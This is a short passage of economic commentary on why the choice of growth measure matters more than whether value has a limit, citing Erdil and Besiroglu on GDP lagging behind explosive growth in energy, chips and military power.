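For the next century, the choice of what to measure matters more than whether value has an ultimate limit. GDP weights each product by its price, so products that become extremely cheap count for less and less. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that people's preference for human therapists or teachers could hold down GDP growth while energy use, chip production and military strength grew explosively. A model of military power can use the ceilings on energy and materials directly, but a model of living standards needs a ceiling on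 value, which nobody can calculate with any confidence.
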